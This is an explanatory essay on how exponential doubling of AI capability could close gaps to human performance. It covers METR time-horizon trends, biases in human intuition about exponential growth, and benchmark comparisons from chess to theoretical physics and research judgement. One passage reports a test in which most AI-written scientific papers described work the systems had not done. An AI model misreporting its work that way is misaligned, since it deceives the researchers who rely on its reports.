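# Exponential growth in AI capability and how quickly it can close the gap to human performance

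## The claim, and how a constant doubling time closes a large gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing software or recognising what is in a photograph. Researchers track their progress by giving AI systems and people the same tasks and comparing the results. On some of these comparisons, AI has improved roughly exponentially since about 2019, meaning its level has grown by the same factor in every equal period. People who forecast from this growth often argue that AI has already passed people in some fields and nearly matched them in others, and that because the growth is steady and exponential, AI will soon close the remaining gaps, including those that look enormous today.

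*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, a group of economists and sustainability researchers, lists image classification, reading comprehension, PhD-level science questions, visual reasoning and competition mathematics among the tasks on which AI systems now match or exceed the average person. It also says that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and concludes that within six years AI will be over 1,000 times as capable as it is today. The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain just over ten seven-month periods and ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. But the doubling is in the length of the tasks, measured by the time a person needs to do them. Calling a model "a thousand times as capable" because it can finish tasks a thousand times as long requires a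 further assumption. The paper adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

The seven-month figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), AI outperformed experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, but the best AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, could not carry out substantial projects by themselves. Less than a year later, METR estimated that the best model could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

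AI has already surpassed people in some fields, as anyone can check. The claim that it will soon surpass them in others is a forecast, and the record supports it only if growth continues at roughly its present rate. Under that assumption, the rest is arithmetic, but it is worth working through slowly because the answers surprise most people, and because some errors in the inputs barely change the result while others make it badly wrong.

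### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Comparing those systems with people requires a human baseline, which is the score or time of a specified group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because a system that beats an average adult may still do much worse than a specialist. O'Neill and colleagues compare AI with the average human being, while METR times people with the appropriate expertise. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

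The gap is the ratio of the human level (or some other target) to the present AI level on a stated scale. If the target is a 100-hour task and the best AI system can manage a one-hour task, the gap is 100. This ratio needs a scale on which "twice as much" means something. Hours seem to meet this requirement, since two hours are twice one hour, but a percentage score of 60 cannot double because the scale stops at 100.

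METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. To find it, METR records how long skilled people take on each task in a large set, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In March 2025, the best models succeeded on almost every task that takes people less than 4 minutes and on fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model at the time, had a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour.

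A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period, rather than increasing by the same amount, as in linear growth. A runner who covers another ten kilometres every hour makes linear progress, while a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour grows exponentially, with a doubling time of one hour. Exponential growth can also be very slow, as when a quantity doubles once a century, although people often use "exponential" just to mean fast.

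People who study exponential growth usually plot it on a logarithmic scale. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor instead of adding the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its steepness gives the doubling time. METR plots time horizons this way, so, as Lee points out, a straight line on its chart already means exponential progress, and a point above the line means faster than exponential progress.

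### Time to close a gap

Call the present AI level A, the human level H and the doubling time T. After a time t the AI level is A × 2^(t/T). It reaches the human level when 2^(t/T) equals H/A, and H/A is the gap, G. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

**time to close the gap = T × log₂(G)**

The term log₂(G) is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. For a 100-fold gap, it is about 6.64, since six doublings give a factor of 64 and seven give 128.

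The time needed to close a gap is the number of doublings required multiplied by the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days when it fitted only models from 2023 onward, and 89 days for models from 2024 onward. At those rates, a 100-fold gap closes in about 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6 years, respectively.

| Gap | Doublings | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
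|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 6.64 | 3.6 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.3 years | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 10.7 years | 7.1 years | 4.9 years |

The forecast's appeal comes from the bottom row. At a doubling time of 131 days, a millionfold gap closes in about seven years, even though a gap that large sounds like a reason to stop worrying. Each further factor of 1,000 takes ten more doublings, however large the gap already is.

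The same formula can be used to calculate a doubling time from two measurements. Lee reports a horizon of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 35 months, so the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months, or 142 days. Two points are too few for a reliable fit, but the result is close to METR's 131 days.

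### Which mistakes matter

Misjudging the gap by a factor of ten changes the estimate by log₂(10), or 3.32, doublings, whatever the size of the gap. This could happen if the human baseline came from the wrong people or the tasks were easier than real ones. With a doubling time of seven months, the error shifts the arrival date by 23 months, which is why METR could write in 2025 that measurements off by a factor of ten change the arrival time by only around two years. With a doubling time of 131 days, the same error shifts it by 14 months.

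An error in the doubling time, by contrast, multiplies the whole estimate. If the true doubling time is twice the assumed one, every entry in the table doubles. That adds 1.8 years to the estimate for a tenfold gap and more than ten years to the estimate for a millionfold gap. METR initially gave an uncertainty range of one to four doublings a year, which means a 100-fold gap would take between 1.7 and 6.6 years to close.

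In METR's figures, uncertainty about the doubling time moves the date more than uncertainty about the starting level. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee also reports, runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range so wide that METR's staff have warned the public about it. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours and the doubling time is 131 days, the climb takes 3.1 years from 5 hours, 2.6 years from 12 hours and 1.8 years from 66 hours. The thirteenfold uncertainty about the starting level therefore moves the date by 1.3 years. From 12 hours, METR's other doubling times give 1.8 years at 89 days and 4.0 years at 196 days, a difference of 2.2 years. Uncertainty about the level is unlikely to go away soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update, that those capabilities are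 also getting harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR had treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, which leaves out the people who failed and the tasks that no one in the sample completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent. By the formula, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days each, and a 10 percent change in the doubling time changes the time needed to close a 100-fold gap by about three months. Neither would change a forecast much.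 ErnestScribbler also notes that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones. This bias could change the rate, and METR's public data is not enough to check for it.

The larger uncertainty is which period of past data to extrapolate from, and measuring individual models more carefully would not resolve it. METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days differ by more than a factor of two, even though they describe overlapping sets of models on the same scale. In its 2025 article, METR found that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier.

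AI's level and doubling time both vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in software and reasoning were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a system has to operate a screen as a person does, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a delay of roughly two years for a 40- to 100-fold deficit. In self-driving, METR measured only about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that pace a 100-fold gap takes 11 years to close. A field that is far behind but growing quickly can therefore overtake one that is nearly there but growing slowly, and a forecast for a job that needs both kinds of skill depends on whichever takes longer to reach human level.

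### Why the end looks sudden

A gap of 20 doublings is about a millionfold. After ten doublings, half the time has passed and the level is at 0.1 percent of the target. It reaches 3 percent after fifteen doublings and 50 percent after nineteen, and the last doubling covers the other half. Every doubling takes the same time, but on a chart with a linear scale the line looks almost flat for most of its length and then rises steeply.

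The physicist Albert Bartlett used to make this point with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. Toback applies the story to AI in *The AI Bottle* and notes that five minutes before noon the bottle is still 97 percent empty. It fills so late because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. In the old tale of the chessboard, the first square holds one grain and each later square holds twice as many as the one before, so the 64 squares hold 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains in total (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). The last square alone holds one more grain than all the others combined.

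The best-known version of the argument about AI is probably one that journalist Kevin Drum published in *Mother Jones* in May 2013. The forum post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* quotes it at length. Drum imagines that Lake Michigan is empty in 1940 and that someone adds water every eighteen months, starting with one fluid ounce and doubling the amount each time. By 2010 the lake bed has a few inches of water here and there, and by 2025 the lake is full.

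Drum explained his numbers in a passage that Jed copied to a mailing list. The first programmable computer dates from about 1940. A doubling every eighteen months is a popular version of Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a regular pace. The volume of Lake Michigan in fluid ounces roughly equals the number of calculations a human brain performs per second.

The figures check out. The table uses a lake volume of about 4,900 cubic kilometres, or 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces, and an average depth of about 280 feet. The third column includes only the pours completed by the start of each year, while the fourth is calculated as if the doubling were continuous. The depths are for water spread evenly.

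| Year | Drum's description | Completed pours | Smooth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | around a gallon | 1 gallon | 1.6 gallons |
| 1960 | a bit more than 150 gallons | 128 gallons | 161 gallons |
| 1970 | 16,000 gallons | 16,384 gallons | 16,384 gallons |
| 2000 | a slight sheen, maybe | 0.04 inches | 0.04 inches |
| 2010 | a few inches here and there | 3 inches | 4.5 inches |
| 2020 | about 40 feet | 30 feet | 38 feet |
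| 2025 | full | 87% full, then full by mid-year | already full in 2024 |

The lake is an imperfect match for the brain, but the mismatch affects the finishing date much less than the doubling time does. *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (Wood, 2013) reports Drum's estimate, given in an interview, that the brain performs 10 petaflops, or 10^16 calculations per second. The lake holds about seventeen times that many ounces. A computer that managed one calculation per second in 1940 and doubled its speed every eighteen months would pass 10^16 around 2020, so a seventeenfold error in the target moves the finishing date by only about five years out of eighty-five. O'Neill and colleagues put the doubling time in Moore's law at about two years, which is also a standard figure. At that rate the lake would be full in 2052, more than a quarter of a century later than with an eighteen-month doubling time.

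Drum was writing about raw computing power, and whether machines matched people when the hardware did is a separate question. But his explanation of why nobody noticed the progress applies to any long exponential. In a passage that The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) reprinted, he traced computers from a trillionth of the power of a human brain to a billionth, then a millionth, then a thousandth. Each step was a thousandfold gain, but none looked like progress toward intelligence, because even a thousandth of a human brain's power is only about that of a hamster's brain. One more thousandfold gain brings computers to the power of a human brain.

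Psychologists have studied this failure of intuition since the 1970s as exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, uses Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias. The most often repeated result comes from Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975. As Teichman and Zamir summarise it, 90 percent of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it. Those numbers deserve less trust than they usually get, because Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, re-examined the study and judged it seriously flawed, even though researchers cite it more and more.

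Another study found the same bias when people recalled growth they had just lived through. In March 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their paper, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, reports that participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average answers formed nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent.

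The way a chart is drawn affects how well people predict exponential growth. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. People guessed much too low on ordinary axes, and did worst when the axis was extended to fit a more advanced outbreak, which flattened the early growth against the bottom of the chart. Their guesses were far better on logarithmic axes, and about right when cases grew by an average of 31 percent a day. A chart of AI levels with the human level marked at the top flattens early growth in much the same way as the extended axis.

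In these experiments, people see a series that really is exponential and extend it badly. The results explain why a correct forecast can sound absurd, and why a feeling that AI is "nowhere near" a target is weak evidence about when AI will reach it. They give no reason to believe that a particular series will stay exponential, so someone who expects the growth of AI to stop may not be making an error of intuition.

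### When the measure is an error rate

Many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot keep doubling, but the error rate can keep halving. If an AI system's current error rate is E, the human error rate is H, and errors halve every T, the system reaches the human level after T × log₂(E/H), the same formula with the ratio inverted. For example, a system that gets 40 percent of its answers wrong, compared with 5 percent for people, makes eight times as many errors. Its error rate falls to 20 percent, then 10, then 5, so it matches people after three halving periods.

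The steady pace is hard to see in the scores that people usually quote. As they rise from 60 percent to 80, 90 and 95, the error rate halves each time, but the gains shrink from 20 points to 10 and then 5, so progress seems to be slowing. The same kind of process can look like a sudden late surge on a measure with no upper limit and like a slowdown on a score that stops at 100 percent.

People seem to grasp exponential progress better when they see it as a decline in errors. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people underestimated growth considerably less when it was presented as a decreasing series, in both numbers and graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of the subjects met the statistical standard when they worked from numbers.

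Halving errors and doubling time horizons can be the same improvement measured in two ways. METR observed in 2025 that AI agents often seem to have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many steps together. In the simplest model, each step fails with the same small probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 50 percent when n is about 0.69/p. An agent with a failure rate of 1 percent per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 0.5 percent the length becomes 138. Each halving of the error per step doubles the task length, so an improvement from 99 to 99.5 percent, which looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, would appear as a doubling on METR's chart. Real tasks can be easier than this model implies, because an agent can notice a mistake and fix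 it, but they can also be harder, because steps differ in difficulty and a single hard one can block everything.

### When the doubling time changes

The discussion so far assumes a fixed doubling time. At a constant pace, a gap of seven doublings, a factor of 128, closes in seven periods, where a period is the length of the first doubling. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the one before, the doublings take 1, 1.1, 1.21 periods and so on, for a total of 9.5. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total is 5.2. In general, when every doubling takes r times as long as the previous one, n doublings take (1 − r^n)/(1 − r) periods.

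| Pace | 7 doublings (128-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 9.5 periods | 57.3 periods |
| Constant | 7 periods | 20 periods |
| Each doubling takes 10% less | 5.2 periods | 8.8 periods |

With a first doubling of 131 days, the 128-fold gap closes in 3.4, 2.5 or 1.9 years under the three assumptions, and the millionfold gap closes in 20.6, 7.2 or 3.2 years. A mild drift in the doubling time thus has little effect on the estimate for the smaller gap but dominates the estimate for the larger one. Each extra factor of 1,000 takes only ten more doublings, but this makes huge gaps quick to close only if the pace holds for a long time.

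In the slowing case, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, so any finite gap eventually closes. By contrast, a logistic (S-shaped) curve looks exponential at first and then levels off. If it levels off below the human level, the gap never closes.

The quickening case is an example of faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten periods. The level has grown almost 4-million-fold after nine periods and about 14-trillion-fold after 9.9, and at ten the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the doublings have to stop shortening at some point before then. This limit doesn't necessarily refute a forecast built on such a curve, because the pattern only has to hold until the gap closes. The 128-fold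 gap closes after 5.2 periods, when the latest doubling has taken a little over half as long as the first.

The three paths are hard to tell apart early on. If the first doubling takes 131 days, three doublings take 393 days at a constant pace, 434 if the pace slows and 355 if it speeds up. After more than a year, the constant path is about 40 days from either of the others. That is roughly a third of a doubling, whereas METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.7 doublings.

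## Where AI has passed people and where it has not

The date on which AI "reached human level" can shift by years depending on which people it is compared with. This is easiest to see in chess because it has the longest record.

### Board games

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014. Machines had entered this range by 1957, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI. That date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems not to have given a source.

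Even when the baseline is the best human player, two reasonable tests of when computers overtook people at chess give dates nine years apart. Many people would name 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the winner of one match is not necessarily the stronger player overall. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 and the best human rating was Kasparov's 2,851.

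A lower baseline moves the date much further. If machine ratings had risen evenly from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, they would have passed the average player around 1973 and the professional around 1990. The real rise was surely less even, but a report of "human-level chess" in the 1970s and a denial of it in the 1990s could both have been right if they used different baselines.

Go programs date from 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they were better than human beginners by 1987. This estimate relies on informed guesses because the early programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but Grace adds that a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.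 If the May version would have won even 11 percent of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version should have won at least half.

### Images, speech and reading

Outside games, a widely used record is a chart that Kiela and colleagues drew in 2021 to launch Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that change as models improve. According to Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, they wanted to show how quickly fixed benchmarks saturate. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* is a version with results from 1998 to 2023. It puts tests of image recognition, speech recognition and reading on one scale, where the first AI score on each test is −100 and the human score is 0.

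The rescaling is easy to do by hand for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. A system gets five guesses per photograph and makes an error if all five are wrong. The best system in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the usual human figure is 5.1 percent. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, which is −44 on the rescaled axis. A 2015 system with 4.5 percent is at +3, just above the human line.

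The human figures come from very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) traces the 5.1 percent to the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The human level that AI passed in 2015 is one person's score on 1,500 photographs. AI Impacts also had five untrained people, staff and friends, try the task with no time limit. They got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. If their median error of 19 percent were the zero line, AlexNet would be at +40 instead of −44, though it would still be less accurate than the best of the five.

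A system can also score well on a benchmark's photographs without recognising objects as well as people do. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed object recognition models in real-world applications, although the models did well on existing datasets, including some designed to be hard for machines. One reason was that nobody had a measure of how difficult an image is, so a dataset could consist mostly of easy images without anyone knowing. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, named after a headline in *Nature*, makes the general complaint that the headline was about basic tasks but the evidence was about particular benchmarks.

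### How researchers build a human baseline

Besides choosing the people, researchers have to decide how much to pay and train them, which of their results to use, and what conditions to impose on the machine. Most studies test only one option for each decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests several on the same task, so its results show how much these decisions matter.

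Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift in points, relative to people who chatted about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
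| Random laypeople | 132 crowd workers on £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

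The coached debaters took part in a later round. Measured within each round, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it. AI's lead over crowd workers was twice its lead over coached champions, so a study that compared AI only with crowd workers would have made AI look much further ahead. Canvassers with thousands of conversations behind them did no better than amateurs who had come through a three-week tournament, so job title was a poor guide to skill.

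Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every debater and crowd worker, and none was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of such claims predicted persuasion well across both people and machines. So the AI is better at persuading people by text mainly because it can say more. The advantage still counts for most practical purposes, because people trying to win an argument have no reason to limit the AI's length or speed.

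The same canvassing firm also competed with AI to raise real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised funds for seven years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But the canvassers had to type, and the persuaders and their audience were strangers, so the result may not apply to speech or to people who know each other. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

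ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it, which is a higher bar than a typical participant's performance because it leaves out the players who failed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 percent of levels.

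GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Its best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9 percent in one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 in front at 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so this huge advance took seven months at most.

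*AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to compare programs with beginners and average people, but researchers had tested some of the programs only against experts. Where experts are the only comparison, the first recorded win over people may come long after AI has passed the average person.

### Mathematics and physics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the tier, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 and describes the benchmark as saturated. If we ignore the revision, the error rate fell from about 95 percent to 2.4 percent, halving a little over five times in fourteen months.

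A percentage like this compares AI with people only if people have taken the same test. Open problems offer a more direct comparison, because the baseline is every mathematician who has tried them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they can. AI agents have also settled the "dying percolation conjecture", about whether a random network at its critical density contains an infinite connected piece. For some open problems, the person who prompted the agent had no formal mathematical expertise.

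Solving open problems is the hardest test of AI against human ability, and AI has passed it repeatedly. But the record is a one-sided measure of general ability, because solved problems make news and nobody keeps a comparable list of the open problems AI has failed to solve.

Chandra and colleagues themselves tested AI on more routine problems. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, all drawn from current research and solvable with known methods. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the two models with openly available weights got 27 and 21. The researchers ran each agent only once, so a difference of two or three problems may be chance.

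No group of people took this test, so the human baseline is an estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. For one problem, about a type of black hole, a physicist who co-wrote the paper it builds on took about a day to adapt the old calculation. The closest thing to a human score came by accident, when graders marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems and then found that the error was in the expert's solution. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading agents now match world experts at concrete calculation and can work across far more areas of physics than any one physicist.

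Yet they know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by AI working alone. In research, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has found a question worth asking and turned it into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Agents are also poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They have no measurements to support these impressions.

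### Research judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, also tried to measure this kind of judgement. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked whether they chose the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human colleague. Guessing would give 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for 92 pairs, so even the best result is just under two standard deviations above chance. Almost all the other models scored closer to chance.

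The 77 percent depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when the team used only judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and to 77 percent when it also required the two scores to be at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A stricter way of counting gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs. People are clearly ahead on proposals they agree about, but it's hard to say what being ahead would mean on an ordinary pair, where researchers often disagree.

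A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on this kind of test wherever it disagreed with them, because the experts' preferences count as the right answers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing AI proposals with the research that people later published. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature up to 2025, and the benchmark scores them by how closely they match papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on chance of success.

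The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst in this review, whereas they should have done well if AI were having good ideas that people had overlooked. This is decent evidence of a real deficit, though the judges were again human experts, and the human ideas all came from published work, which leaves out most of those that came to nothing.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which scored results instead of opinions, found the opposite. It set eight open-ended machine learning problems. The person or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted their outcomes, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline, which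 is much stricter than the median that ARC-AGI-3 uses. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, reaching the same results 2.3 times as fast in computing time, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The estimate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so that model may be no better than the best expert.

These findings are compatible. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the goal is fixed and every experiment gives a measured result within hours, so a model can quickly correct a bad idea. There is no such feedback when choosing among proposals. On present evidence, people are better at deciding what is worth trying, but AI has caught up with them at finding out what works once someone has set the goal.

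AI also does badly at carrying a scientific project through to a trustworthy paper. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open problems from specialists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' requirements, and 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. No people attempted the problems under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether human experts would have met all the requirements.

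### Physical work

There is much less evidence on physical skill. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* places robots in the "fumbling and slow part" of the human range on some tasks. It also cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that, in twenty years, robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level. Both are impressions without a measured baseline, and they are several years old, too old to describe the robots of 2026. Even at one percent, human-level grasping could still have been close in time, because a 100-fold gap closes quickly if the doubling time is short. The closest thing to a measured rate of progress is METR's figure for self-driving, which is slow compared with progress in software.

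### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave a well-known reason to expect AI to move very quickly from the level of an ordinary person in a field to the level of the best. In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he argued that the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny next to the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, because both people have the same kind of brain with the same parts. They seem to be at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence only in everyday life. If the effort of building AI follows the same scale, AI should spend a long time below the human range and then cross it almost at once.

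Grace (2015) replied in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that even though human brains are similar, AI may still need much engineering to get from low to high human ability. An analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one takes an afternoon, but someone whose first car crawls at the same speed is still far from building a rocket car. Similarly, a less able human brain may be a good design with faults. Harmful mutations would produce a spread of ability among people whether intelligence was easy or hard to engineer, so the spread is little evidence of how fast AI will cross it.

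The historical record is a better guide. The figures for draughts and StarCraft, a strategy video game, come from AI Impacts (2020).

| Field | Lower level | Upper level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | best player | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | best player | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
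| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

AI did not cross the human range at once in any of the games. ImageNet is a weak counterexample. AI took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only 3 more to reach that of a trained one, but the 14 years are counted from LeNet, a 1998 image classifier, and ImageNet did not exist until 2009. The upper level is also modest, because nobody devotes their life to labelling photographs as people do to chess. AI Impacts therefore notes that the performance of a highly talented and trained person on ImageNet is unknown.

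The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves. In chess, a rating lead of about 120 points doubles the odds of winning, so the 2,102 points between the 1957 program and Rybka amount to about 17.5 doublings, one every 2.8 years on average. On ImageNet, going from the median volunteer's 19 percent error to the trained annotator's 5.1 percent takes only 1.9 halvings, and AI was halving its errors about every 1.7 years. The comparison is rough because odds and error rates are different quantities, but it suggests that chess took much longer mostly because its human range is much wider.

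Human skill spans an even narrower range in persuasion. Coached champions shifted opinions about twice as far as random crowd workers did, or one doubling, and AI was about half a doubling above the champions.

The games may also be a poor test of what Yudkowsky meant. A chess beginner is mostly someone who has not practised, so the gap between beginner and champion reflects years of training as well as differences between brains. The range would be much narrower among people who had all trained hard. There is also a selection effect, because people stage contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, and that period lasts longest in fields where human ability varies widely. AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

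The record of recent general-purpose models looks different. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, language models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 (roughly the top fifth) in 2023 and 2024, wherever the two could be compared. By the autumn of 2026, the best models matched world experts at calculations in theoretical physics. Models still trail people on research proposals. On problems with checkable answers, they seem to have gone from the level of a good schoolchild to that of a leading specialist in about three years, though the two comparisons used different tests.

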